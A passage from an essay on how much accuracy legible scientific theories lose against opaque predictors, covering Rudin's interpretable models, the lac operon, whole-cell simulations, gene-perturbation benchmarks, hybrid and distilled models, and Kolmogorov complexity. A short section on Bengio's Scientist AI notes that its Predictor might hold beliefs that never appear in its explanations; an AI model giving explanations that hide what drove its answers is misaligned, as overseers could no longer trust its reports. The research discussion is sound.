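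Most of the evidence that legible theories lose little accuracy comes from tables such as criminal records, loan applications and medical charts, where each column already means something. Amino-acid sequences, atomic positions and maps of air pressure are more like photographs, with many raw numbers that mean little on their own but together often largely determine the answer. We can't tell from Rudin's results how much accuracy a legible theory would lose on this kind of data, where opaque predictors have had their best-known successes.

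Rudin's argument also conflicts with Deutsch's standard. A large Rashomon set means that many models fit about equally well, so each of them is easy to vary. Anyone can follow the three rules for predicting arrests, but a different list might have worked just as well. Rudin doesn't claim that the rules explain crime, and notes that past crimes help predict future ones without causing them. Rudin prefers to look for causes with other methods, such as comparing people who match on almost everything except the factor in question. So even where a legible model loses little accuracy, it may be something people can check and correct without providing the causal explanation that Cox and Efron wanted.

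### Short theories and limited memories

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, try to explain why people want short theories. They think that understanding something means having a mental model of how its parts relate, which lets people make predictions. Understanding also makes compression possible, because nobody needs to store what the model can predict. But a person can compress data without understanding what the data describe. A stenographer could make Tycho Brahe's planetary records much shorter by copying them in shorthand, and still not know where Venus will be next month. Kepler instead shortened them by finding regularities in how the planets move.

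Queloz and Beckmann describe a good mental model as one that minimises:

L(future data given model) + λ·L(model)

With λ = 1, this is the description length used earlier, applied to future data. A higher λ favors short theories more strongly. Some of that preference guards against overfitting, but Queloz and Beckmann think people have further reasons for it. People have to remember a theory and work with it in their heads. They also have to show others that they understand it, since a patient can't review a doctor's whole career but can ask for an explanation. And they have to teach what they know, often in a single lesson.

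The shortest theory doesn't always meet these needs. Logicians can define "and", "or" and "not" using a single symbol, ↑, which means "not both". They can also derive propositional logic from one axiom written with it. But "A or B" then becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), so the smaller vocabulary makes ordinary reasoning longer.

Most of these reasons apply only weakly to machines. A machine can store billions of weights, and engineers can copy them to give another machine the same abilities. Queloz and Beckmann expect a system trained only for accuracy to develop "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated to communicate. Shorter models can still help a machine avoid overfitting, but this benefit shrinks as data accumulate, just as the one-factor model lost its advantage after 100 data points.

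The people who rely on the machine still need a demonstration. They can test it on far more cases than they could test a doctor on, but only on cases where they can find out the right answer. An explanation might help them judge its answers in the other cases. Queloz and Beckmann treat good explanations as evidence of understanding because people find it hard to keep producing them without understanding, but the same may not be true of machines.

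Rudin is especially wary of software that fits a second, simpler model to explain an opaque one. If the two models agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong about the other 10%, and even where they agree, they may be using different information. Rudin would rather use a legible model to make the predictions. This works well only where the legible model predicts about as accurately as the opaque one.

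## Mechanisms in biology as understanding without equations

Rudin's three rules for predicting arrests are easy to follow but don't explain crime. Biologists, by contrast, often explain what causes what without a formula, using words and diagrams of molecules joined by arrows. If such explanations count as understanding, short equations are the wrong standard for biology, and failing to find them would be little evidence that people can't understand cells.

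In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, the philosophers Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define a mechanism as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". Entities are things such as molecules, and activities are what they do, such as binding or splitting. For example, when one nerve cell signals another, it releases molecules that drift across a gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. Someone who can't explain how one step leads to the next has only a sketch of a mechanism.

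Machamer and colleagues think universal laws have few, if any, uses in molecular biology. Biologists use Ohm's law to describe currents in nerve cells, but no law describes how proteins bind to stretches of DNA. A biologist who knows the mechanism can still work out what would happen if one letter of the DNA changed.

A mechanism can be easy to follow and wrong. In 1954, James Watson proposed that RNA has holes of different shapes, and that cells build a protein by fitting amino acids into them in order. Most of a cell's RNA is in its ribosomes, which make proteins, and biologists soon found that this RNA hardly differs between species whose DNA differs greatly. It therefore probably didn't have enough differently shaped holes to produce all their different proteins. Because Watson had specified how RNA would put amino acids in order, other biologists could check his proposal and reject it.

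### The lac operon

The gut bacterium *E. coli* can live on lactose, the sugar in milk, but makes the proteins for digesting it only when lactose is present. François Jacob and Jacques Monod worked out the core of the explanation around 1960, and later biologists filled in the molecules. Three neighbouring genes code for the proteins. Next to them is a stretch of DNA called the operator, and together they form the *lac operon*. A separate gene codes for a repressor, a protein that grips the operator and stops the cell from copying the three genes. When lactose enters, the cell turns some of it into a similar sugar, allolactose, which binds to the repressor and makes it let go. The cell then makes an enzyme that splits lactose and a transporter that brings in more. (A further control keeps production low while the cell has glucose.)

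This account contains no equation, but it predicts the results of many interventions:

| Intervention | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Break the repressor gene | The cell makes the proteins even without lactose | Nothing blocks the copying |
| Alter the operator so the repressor can't grip it | The cell makes the proteins even without lactose | The repressor has nowhere to sit |
| Alter the repressor so allolactose can't bind to it | The cell doesn't make the proteins even with lactose | The repressor never lets go |
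| Add IPTG, a chemical that binds to the repressor but that the cell can't digest | The cell makes the proteins without lactose | IPTG does the job of allolactose |

A broken repressor gene and a broken operator both leave the genes on, but the mechanism predicts that adding a second, working copy of the whole region on a separate piece of DNA will tell them apart. If the repressor gene was broken, the second copy restores control, because its repressors spread through the cell and bind to both operators. If the operator was broken, the genes beside it stay on, because an operator affects only the DNA it is part of. Jacob and Monod used bacteria with two copies of the region to make this distinction.

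The account doesn't predict amounts. A fully switched-on cell makes roughly a thousand times as much of the enzyme as a switched-off one, and biologists had to measure that ratio.

### Feedback and timing

The lac operon also contains a loop, since the transporter brings in lactose, which leads the cell to make more transporter. It's hard to tell from the diagram what such a loop will do. In 1957, Aaron Novick and Milton Weiner gave bacteria moderate amounts of a chemical similar to lactose. Some cells were fully on and others were off, rather than all being halfway on, and their descendants stayed that way for many generations.

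A toy model shows how this can happen. Let x be the amount of transporter in a cell. The cell always makes a little, makes more when it already has some, and loses it in proportion to x as it grows and divides:

rate of change of x = 0.05 + b·x²/(1 + x²) − x

Here b sets how fast the switched-on genes can produce the transporter. If b is 1.5, x settles at about 0.05 wherever it starts. If b is 2, x settles at about 0.06 if it starts below 0.67 and at about 1.32 if it starts above. The arrows in the diagram are the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from them whether the cell has a memory.

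In *Dynamic mechanistic explanation* (2010), the philosophers William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen argue that people can follow a sequence of steps in their heads but need a simulation when the steps feed back on one another. They discuss daily body clocks. In fruit flies, a gene called *period* produces a protein that builds up and eventually shuts the gene off. The protein then breaks down and the gene starts again. Depending on the rates and delays, this loop could keep cycling or settle at a steady level, and we can't tell which from the verbal description alone. The parts and activities still provide the explanation, and the equations help us work out what they do together.

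### Whole-cell simulations

Biologists who simulate a mechanism have to decide how much detail to include. In *Simulating is not always understanding*, Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026) compare two simulations of how cells in a frog embryo repeatedly divide. In these cells, a protein called cyclin B builds up until it trips a molecular switch. The cell divides, destroys the protein and starts again. The detailed simulation represents the molecules inside the switch and has 13 free parameters. The smaller one replaces those molecules with the switch's measured response and has three free parameters.

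Both simulations produce similar cycles. The smaller one shows that a switch, plus the build-up and destruction of cyclin B, is enough to produce them, but only the detailed one can explain why there is a switch. The detailed one is also harder to check against the observed timing. When Gelens and colleagues tried 5,000 random settings of its internal rates, a wider range of build-up and destruction rates gave a cycle of about 40 minutes, because a change in one rate could compensate for a change in another.

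Whole-cell simulations go much further. Researchers published one of the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium* in 2012 and a three-dimensional one of a cell with a deliberately minimal genome in 2026. Both track individual kinds of molecule through a complete cell cycle, including metabolism, gene activity and membrane growth.

A biologist can read any single rule in such a simulation and check it against an experiment. But the simulation has thousands of uncertain parameters, some borrowed from related species, and each run takes too much computing for anyone to try all the combinations. Gelens and colleagues conclude that these simulations can predict well and expose gaps in the data, but that nobody has yet done the analysis needed to explain why they behave as they do. By the definition used here, the simulation as a whole is not legible even though its individual rules are, because nobody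 can reason from it. Krakauer's long record of frozen accidents seemed readable because a reader could take the entries one at a time. A reader can't do that with the simulation, because the effect of each reaction depends on hundreds of others.

A simulation with many parts can still be understandable. Some simulations of the cell's internal skeleton contain hundreds of thousands of filaments but only a few rules, so researchers can vary each rule and see which ones produce, say, a contracting ring. Gelens and colleagues think biologists could make whole-cell simulations clearer by stripping them down in stages. This would be easier than with a neural network because each part of the simulation stands for something in the cell, so a researcher who deletes an enzyme knows what is missing.

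### The radio and the microprocessor

All of this assumes that biologists can find the right mechanism. Yuri Lazebnik, who studied cell death, questioned that in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). He imagines biologists who know no electronics trying to repair a radio. They get a large supply of identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time to see which ones stop the music. This would identify a burnt-out part, but a radio can also fail because several adjustable parts are out of tune, and those look normal. An engineer can fix it by using a circuit diagram, which gives the value of every component, to calculate the signal at each point. Lazebnik wanted biologists to adopt a similarly exact language.

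The comparison favours engineers, since people designed radios to match circuit diagrams. Nobody designed cells, and they may not have a diagram as tidy.

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording studied a similar question experimentally in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early Apple, Atari and Commodore computers, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record all 3,510 transistors at every moment and disable any of them, which gave them far better data than neuroscientists have on a brain. Because engineers know how the chip works, Jonas and Kording could also check their results.

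Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and the rest affected only one or two games. This last group carries out simple operations that one game happens to need and another doesn't, but a neuroscientist might conclude that some of these transistors specialise in Donkey Kong. They also found transistors whose activity closely tracked the brightness of the screen but which had no direct role in setting it. Other standard methods picked up patterns, such as the rhythm of the chip's clock, without revealing how the chip stores numbers, adds them and decodes instructions.

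The experiment is good evidence against relying on these methods, but not against explaining things by their mechanisms, because engineers can explain the chip's mechanism. A whole game is also a poor choice of behaviour to study. Testing which transistors the chip needs to add two numbers would probably have revealed more. Combining changes also helps, and is how Jacob and Monod distinguished a broken repressor gene from a broken operator.

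### Predicting the effects of changing a gene

Researchers can now make such changes on a huge scale, using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to raise or lower the activity of one or two genes in each cell. They then measure the activity of thousands of others. There are far too many combinations to test, so several groups have trained deep networks to predict the effects of the untested ones. Some of these networks are *foundation models*, which learn from data on millions of cells before researchers adapt them to the task.

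Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep networks with very simple rules. In one dataset, researchers had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes in K562 cells, a line of leukaemia cells. The networks trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, and then predicted the other half. The simple rule just added the separate effects, on a logarithmic scale:

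predicted activity (A and B) = activity (A) + activity (B) − activity (neither)

All seven networks had substantially larger errors than this rule, which used no data on pairs. The rule does well because genes seldom interact by this measure. Only 5,035 of the 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene (about 4%) departed detectably from the sum. Biologists would most like to predict those exceptions, which the additive rule by definition can't do. But none of the networks identified them better than a rule that always predicts no change.

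Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested whether networks could predict the effect of changing a gene that was never changed in the training data. On three further datasets, no network consistently beat a linear model, or even a rule that predicts the same average response for every gene.

That average is easy to understand, but it isn't a mechanism. It is the same whichever gene has changed, so it can't help anyone choose a drug target. The comparison showed that these networks had learned little specific to each gene, but not that biologists' own explanations predict well.

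Roohani, Huang and Leskovec came closer to testing those explanations in *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, which introduced GEARS, one of the seven networks. GEARS was more accurate than a method that first infers which genes regulate which, and then passes the effect of each change along those links. *A recap of virtual cell releases circa June 2025* (2025), a researcher's blog post, describes causal networks as "down and out", though its author would like them back.

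### Replies to the comparison

Defenders of deep networks mostly object to how Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues measured error. Cells often respond in similar ways whichever gene has changed, so a rule that predicts only the shared response can score well. Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, used 14 datasets to test whether each of 13 measures could separate predictions known to be good from those known to be uninformative. Common measures, including mean squared error, often did this badly. On the measures that did it well, deep networks beat the average and the linear model, and sometimes the additive rule.

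The choice of measure can reverse the result even for a single model. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) reports a test on synthetic data in which the model's predictions were specific enough to identify which gene had changed about 96% of the time, but its error across all genes was worse than the error from predicting the average.

Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, accept that every measure has drawbacks. Squared error, for instance, is sensitive to outliers, and noise can dominate a score that covers all genes. But scoring only the most affected genes, as some critics prefer, leaves out every case where the right answer is "no change".

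The strongest results for foundation models come from *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction* (Cole, Huizing and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work at GenBio AI, a company that builds such models, and tested more than 600. Their main dataset covers about 2,000 genes in each of four cell lines. In K562 cells, the best single model closed 77% of the gap between the error from predicting the average and an estimate of unavoidable experimental error, a completeness of 0.77. Combining many models closed the whole gap in two of the cell lines, and 86% and 53% in the others. For drugs, though, no model convincingly beat the simple rules at predicting how much each gene's activity would change.

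The best single model used a map of which proteins interact, built from biologists' existing knowledge. To predict the effect of turning down a gene, it found the genes with the most similar positions on the map and averaged their measured effects. The ten best sources of information in Cole and colleagues' ranking all came from prior knowledge of this kind, including written descriptions of what genes do. Foundation models trained only on cells, DNA or proteins did worse.

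Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They tried eight methods on six datasets, and the best overall was a random forest that used the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what biologists know about each gene's role. For the most strongly affected genes, its predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.55, compared with 0.49 for the average, 0.48 for the linear model of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, and 0.45 for GEARS. Even so, the random forest's list of the most affected genes included only about 7% of the genes that belonged on it. The test left out some of the newest networks, and Panagopoulos and colleagues didn't tune any of the methods.

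By late 2026, some deep models clearly beat simple rules at this task, given enough data and a suitable measure. But making the network more complex doesn't reliably help, and using knowledge of what genes do often helps more.

### Directions and quantities

The lac operon account predicts whether a change will turn the genes on or off, and it identifies the repressor, the operator and allolactose as places to intervene. Biologists can't yet do the same for every gene in a human cell. *AmbiModBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often a model could predict whether each of the 100 most affected genes would become more or less active. Its main model beat the average response by 2.31 percentage points in one cell line but showed no improvement in K562 cells.

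How much accuracy we lose by relying on a mechanism therefore depends on the question. A biologist who wants to keep the lac genes switched on can work out from the mechanism that breaking the repressor gene will do it, and a large network could hardly improve on that answer. But no mechanism predicts the size of the change in each of 8,000 human genes nearly as well as the best fitted models do. Those models rely heavily on existing knowledge of how genes and proteins work, so that knowledge helps with prediction even where nobody can calculate the numbers from it directly.

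## The case for joining legible theories to opaque calculation

Biological knowledge improved the fitted models of genes, and a *hybrid model* builds in such knowledge. It combines readable equations or rules with fitted neural components, which people usually can't read. Its supporters hope to keep the theory legible without giving up the accuracy of a large network.

The most ambitious proposal of this kind is Scientist AI, described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) designed it mainly for safety, to answer questions about the world without pursuing goals of its own. Its *world model* proposes theories about what causes what, written in ordinary or formal language. Its *inference machine*, a neural network, uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is.

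The world model doesn't settle on one theory. It gives each a weight:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × P(data given theory)

Each extra bit halves a theory's weight, so a theory that is ten bits longer than an equally accurate rival gets about a thousandth of the rival's weight. The theory with the shortest description length gets the most weight. The inference machine should then answer with the weighted average of all the theories' predictions.

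### Short rules and long calculations

The main reason to join a legible theory to opaque calculation is that stating how something works usually takes much less information than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but no computer can work out perfect play, and strong programs such as AlphaGo need large networks. A program that has the rules can also generate as many practice games as its computing power allows, so it doesn't have to train on the limited supply of games between human experts.

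In physics, the basic equations are short, and a fairly small number of well-chosen experiments could in principle identify them. But predicting how a collection of molecules will behave takes a computationally intensive simulation or a large neural network. In Scientist AI, the world model would generate artificial examples and the inference machine would train on them, so the system would need real data mostly to find the right theories.

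*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that this pattern "seems generally true and probably has an explanation", but doesn't give one. Go and physics are also favourable examples, because people invented the rules of Go and already know many of the rules of physics. The rules of a system produced by many frozen accidents, such as a genome, may be nearly as long as the record of what happened. Artificial examples also inherit any mistake in the theory that generated them.

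### Why a machine might prefer chemistry to quantum mechanics

To weigh a theory, the system has to estimate how probable that theory makes the data. It may need the inference machine for this too. If the calculation is too hard, the estimate will be poor, and even a true theory will lose weight.

Suppose a chemical theory takes 30 bits more to state than quantum mechanics. For some measurements of large molecules, an exact quantum calculation would leave 100 bits of corrections, and the chemical theory would leave 120. The total description, theory plus corrections, would then be 50 bits shorter with quantum mechanics. But if the network can only approximate the quantum calculation, and the corrections grow to 180 bits, the total is 30 bits shorter with the chemical theory. Quantum mechanics would still give the shorter total for molecules small enough to calculate properly.

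Under the proposal, biology would displace chemistry in the same way for still larger systems. At each step, the machine gives up some generality and precision to get answers it can calculate. This is a good reason to think an AI would use theories at several levels, as people do, but a weaker reason to think it would use the same ones, since a machine that can calculate far more than a chemist has less need of a chemist's approximations.

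### The claim about accuracy

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* claims that Scientist AI could be much more interpretable than a single large network, with "as strong or stronger predictive power". The world model would break a theory into many small mechanisms, each linking a few variables to their direct causes. People could examine the mechanisms one at a time. According to the paper, this structure should also generalize better to new situations. Only the theories would need to be readable, so the inference machine could use any method of calculation that works.

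A short theory can be unintelligible, even though the preference for short theories is also meant to make them readable. The six-symbol formula that Desmond's search ranked first is an example. Dividing a theory into small mechanisms doesn't guarantee legibility either. Biologists can read every rule in a whole-cell simulation and still be unable to reason from the simulation as a whole.

The proposal also concedes that the more precise answer to a particular question "will generally remain uninterpretable". A physicist may know the laws that govern water and still judge by intuition how a stream will flow. Scientist AI would answer similarly, but users could ask for an explanation and then for more detail about any part.

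Where nobody has found a readable theory, the world model could specify a fitted predictor instead. This would be a last resort because such a predictor takes so long to state: a million parameters at 16 bits each take 16 million bits. With enough data, though, a small gain in accuracy can justify a very large opaque part. If the predictor shortens the corrections by 0.1 bits per observation compared with a short readable theory, then after about 160 million observations the predictor and its corrections will together be shorter than the theory and its corrections.

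This fallback makes the claim about accuracy more plausible. In the ideal version of the system, the average includes the fitted predictor, so the system's total corrections can exceed the predictor's by no more than the number of bits needed to state the predictor, however much data arrives. No real computer can average over every theory, though, so in practice the system has to find the good ones. The fallback also doesn't make the system more legible, and in a domain with no short theory, it might make most of the predictions.

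### What researchers have tested

Evidence for the separate steps varies a great deal:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A network proposes causal theories in proportion to their weights | Experiments on small theories in particular domains |
| A network learns from examples generated by known rules | Strong results in games and simulated environments |
| A network learns from examples generated by a model that was itself learned | Generally less successful |
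| The whole system matches a single large network while being easier to interpret | Argument only |

King describes an older machine that worked with explicit theories, a robot called Adam that studied yeast genes in the 2000s. Adam represented competing hypotheses in logic, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran those experiments and revised the hypotheses' probabilities. Its theories were legible because people had supplied the language for them. Scientist AI would have to do something similar for almost any subject.

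LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025, is now developing the design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts, a Predictor and an Explainer. The Predictor is a neural network that estimates the probability that a statement is true. It can answer directly, or the Explainer can first propose other statements that bear on the question.

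For example, suppose someone asks whether a compound will lower blood pressure. The Explainer proposes the statement "the compound blocks enzyme E", and the Predictor gives it a probability of 0.7. The Predictor also estimates a 0.9 chance of lower blood pressure if the statement is true and a 0.2 chance if it is false, so the answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The user can see which statement the answer depends on and dispute the 0.7, whereas a direct answer would come with no such explanation. However, the 0.7 itself still comes from an opaque neural network.

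The training data would separate facts from claims. The data might record as fact that the Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, and the Predictor would estimate whether the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for this sorting but have no finished algorithm.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that the new format needn't reduce predictive ability. For any opening passage, the Predictor could estimate the probability of each possible next word, as an ordinary language model does. An accurate Predictor would therefore have to retain the information that a language model uses. But they say they haven't verified that current training methods would produce an accurate Predictor, and their guarantees of accuracy apply in the limit of infinite data and computing.

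LawZero has also published a non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, and an experimental paper on whether language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. LawZero's plain-language *The Case for Scientist AI* calls the Predictor a "queryable" network of theories and says that the assumptions behind it would benefit from empirical testing. None of these works compares the design's accuracy or legibility with those of an ordinary neural network. In July 2026, LawZero announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components at scale (LawZero, 2026).

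### A neural term inside an equation

Researchers have already built and tested much simpler hybrids. Christopher Rackauckas and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Differential Equations for Scientific Machine Learning*, put neural networks inside differential equations to stand in for the terms nobody knows. One of their examples uses a standard model of predators and prey:

rate of change of prey = a·x − b·x·y

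rate of change of predators = c·x·y − d·y

Here x is the number of prey and y the number of predators. The researchers assumed that prey breed and that predators die off without food, but pretended not to know how the two species affect each other. They replaced both terms containing x·y with a neural network and trained it on a short simulated record. A search for short formulas that matched the network's output then recovered the product x·y. With the formula in place of the network, the equations reproduced later cycles outside the training data.

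The known terms made the search easier by leaving less to explain. The simulated data and the simplicity of the missing terms also helped. Philipps, Schmid and Hasenauer (2025), in *Current state and open problems in universal differential equations for systems biology*, tried this kind of hybrid in more realistic biological settings and found that noise and scarce data made it perform significantly worse.

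A network inside an equation can also make the readable part misleading. Suppose a drug leaves the blood at a rate of 0.5x, where x is its concentration, and someone fits this hybrid:

rate of change of x = −k·x + N(x)

The predictions are the same whether k is 0.5 and the neural network N contributes nothing, or k is 0.3 and N contributes −0.2x. A doctor who reads k as the rate at which the body clears the drug could therefore be badly wrong, even though the model fits perfectly.

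*Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting* (Yin and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by looking for the smallest neural correction that makes the equation fit. In the drug example, that would give k = 0.5. Yin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum, using an equation that left out friction. The logarithm of the mean squared error was −0.14 for the equation alone, −2.84 for a neural network alone and −7.86 for the hybrid. The hybrid also made the readable part more accurate, reducing the error in the equation's one parameter, which sets the timing, from 13.2% to 4.0%. Fitting the equation alone had distorted that parameter to make up for the missing friction.

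Some weather models, such as NeuralGCM, also join known equations to neural terms, but there the network stays in the finished model.

### Turning a network into a formula

*Distillation* into a formula means training a network and then searching for a formula that reproduces what it has learned. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Miles Cranmer, who also developed PySR, and his colleagues made the search easier by using a network made of separate parts. One part calculates how each object affects a neighbour, and another combines those effects into a prediction. The researchers limited how much information could pass between the parts and then looked for a formula for each part separately. If there are a million candidates for each formula, a search for both at once covers a trillion pairs, while separate searches cover two million formulas.

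They applied the method to clumps of dark matter in a simulated universe, predicting how dense each clump's surroundings were from the clumps nearby. The average errors were:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Same guess for every clump | 0.421 |
| Simple hand-designed formula | 0.121 |
| Distilled formula | 0.088 |

The distilled formula adds up the influence of neighbouring clumps, with heavier and closer ones usually counting for more. In a second test, the researchers left the densest surroundings out of the training data. The formula was less accurate than the network on the data that remained, with an error of 0.081 compared with 0.063, but more accurate on the cases they had left out, with an error of 0.089 compared with 0.142.

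*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos et al., 2022) applied a similar network to 30 years of positions of the Sun, planets and large moons, and recovered both Newton's law of gravitation and the bodies' estimated masses. Vafa and colleagues had found no such law in their transformer. Lemos and colleagues probably found one partly because they had decided in advance what kind of formula it should be. They built Newton's second and third laws of motion into the network, so one part of it had to represent a force between two bodies.

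Jacobson and colleagues avoid a separate search by building a network out of mathematical functions, such as squares, sines and logarithms. They train it, remove the connections that contribute least, retrain what remains and repeat. To judge a connection's contribution, they multiply its weight by the average signal passing through it, since a small weight on a strong signal can matter more than a large weight on a weak one. They can write out every version as an equation and choose among them using a score similar to description length. But their method also allows ordinary neural units where a short combination of those functions fits badly. An equation containing many of these units is explicit but not much easier to understand than the original network.

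Rudin's warning about explanations of opaque models applies less when a formula replaces the network, because researchers can test the formula's own predictions and don't need to know whether it agrees with the network.

### Finding what a theory misses

People can also use an opaque model to improve a theory without including the model in it. *Scaling up psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) studies the Moral Machine, a website where people decide whom a self-driving car should save. The full dataset contains roughly 40 million decisions. The paper starts with a simple model that gives each type of person or animal a value and adds up the values on each side.

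Scientists often look for what a theory is missing in the cases where its errors are largest, but in a dataset like this one, many of those errors are just noise. Suppose the model predicts that 60% of people will save a certain group, and all four people who saw that case did so. Even if the prediction is correct, this would happen 13% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on the data and compared the simple model's predictions with the network's. If the network also predicts about 60%, there is probably nothing to explain, but if it predicts 85%, the theory is probably missing something.

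By repeating this comparison, they found principles that improved the simple model, including some about age and sex. They also found that people's judgments of someone who crosses illegally depend on whether that person is old enough to be responsible. They checked some of these effects in separate data.

Binz and colleagues (2025) used the same method in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices from psychology experiments. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from several experts, some more reliable than others. The first readable theory was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. Its AIC, a score where lower is better, was 181.7, while Centaur's was 72.5.

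The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the theory didn't. People sometimes preferred a product with fewer positive ratings if a more reliable expert liked it. A revised theory in which people weigh both considerations had an AIC of 71.7, so in this experiment the readable theory was not measurably less accurate than Centaur. The experiment was small and simple, however, and a better predictor than Centaur may be possible.

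### Programs written by language models

A legible theory can also be a short computer program. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro and colleagues (2025) searched for programs that predict how people, rats and fruit flies learn which of several options brings a reward. A language model wrote candidate programs, and ordinary software fitted each program's parameters to the subjects' choices and scored its predictions. The best programs went back to the language model as examples to improve on.

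This resembles PySR's selective breeding, except that the language model proposes the changes. It can draw on what people have written about learning and memory, so it wastes fewer attempts on nonsensical expressions. For all three species, the programs predicted choices better than the best models scientists had designed by hand. The researchers could also read the programs as hypotheses about how the animals learn.

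Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models*, applied a similar method to decision-making, learning, planning and memory, using one human dataset for each. The generated models matched or beat the best specialised models in the literature.

These results suggest that legible theories can lose much less accuracy than hand-made ones do, since some of the gap exists only because nobody has tried enough readable alternatives. But the results come from simple laboratory tasks with few inputs, and it's unclear how readable the programs would be for something like a cell. The most accurate program may also contain steps with no clear meaning, and descriptive variable names can make those steps look better understood than they are.

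### How legible is a hybrid?

Critics can object that a hybrid's neural part limits how legible it can be. This objection fully applies to models that still run a neural network when used, including Scientist AI, but not to a distilled formula or a generated program, which can be used without the opaque model that produced it.

A network's opacity matters less when people can check its output against an equation. If a network proposes a solution to a known equation, someone can put the solution back into the equation and see whether it fits, without knowing how the network found it. If a network corrects an equation, someone can measure the size of the correction and see where it grows. Neither check works when a network estimates the probability that a drug is safe, because there is no equation to compare the estimate with. People can only check whether events the network gives a 10% chance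 happen about 10% of the time, and that tells them little about an unusual case.

Bengio and colleagues argue that training would discourage misleading explanations. The Predictor has to give consistent probabilities to the statements in an explanation and to the conclusion, so training would penalise an argument that doesn't support its conclusion. They accept that the network might still hold beliefs that it can't put into words and that never appear in its explanations. A user could then follow every statement in an explanation and still not know everything that affected the answer.

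## Computational irreducibility and whether a short law can be ruled out

Linehan expects that the theory of an economy or a climate will always need a vast number of weights. People who search for formulas can reply that short laws may exist that nobody has found yet. Settling the question for a particular domain would require finding a short law or proving that there isn't one. Mathematicians know a good deal about when such a proof is possible.

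### Counting short programs

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the string and stops. Chibbaro and Vulpiani (2017), in *Compressibility, laws of nature, initial conditions and complexity*, illustrate it with sequences of 0s and 1s. A program can print a million 1s with the single instruction "write 1 a million times", and the program for 101010… is hardly longer. The shortest program for a million coin flips is usually about as long as the list of results. The choice of programming language matters little, because translating one language into another adds a fixed number of bits, however long the string.

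Counting shows that most strings are like the coin flips. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than n − c bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one n-bit string in 2ᶜ can be printed by a program more than c bits shorter than the string. For c = 20, that is fewer than one in a million.

The count doesn't apply to any particular dataset, since natural data aren't drawn at random from all possible strings. Nersissian (2026) met this difficulty in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, which uses combinations of standard blocks to describe the patterns that a simple rule generates. A counting argument proves that almost all patterns of a given density need a huge number of blocks, but the rule generates a very special selection of patterns, which could be among the exceptions.

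### Chaitin's theorem

In the early 1970s, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that this difficulty is unavoidable for long strings. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can check. For any formal system that proves only true statements, there is a number L such that the system can't prove that any particular string has complexity greater than L.

To see why, suppose that the axioms and a program for working through all possible proofs take 10,000 bits. Someone adds a 500-bit instruction to search for a proof that some string has a complexity above 12,000, then print that string and stop. If the search succeeded, a program of 10,500 bits would print a string that had supposedly been proved to require more than 12,000. The proof would be false, so the system can't contain it. We know from counting that nearly all strings of a million bits have a complexity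 above 12,000, but this system can't prove that any particular one does.

A scientist who suspects that a large dataset has no description shorter than a million bits therefore can't expect to prove it. Chaitin's theorem is less of an obstacle to ruling out a compact law, for two reasons. First, a law that fits in a few lines might take only a few hundred bits, which may be well below L. Second, the theorem covers every possible program, including those that run for an extremely long time before printing anything, and there is no general way to tell whether such a program will ever stop.

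A short law can be ruled out when the search is limited to ordinary formulas. If someone fixes the allowed operations, the maximum size, the precision of the constants and the error they will tolerate, the list of formulas is finite and a computer can try them all. Desmond's exhaustive search does this for short formulas. If no formula on the list fits, no law exists within those limits.

Search time rises quickly, since each extra bit doubles the number of candidates. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ candidates of 100 bits, and a computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years. A search can also fail if the scientist measured the wrong things, because no formula on the list will include a variable that nobody has thought of.

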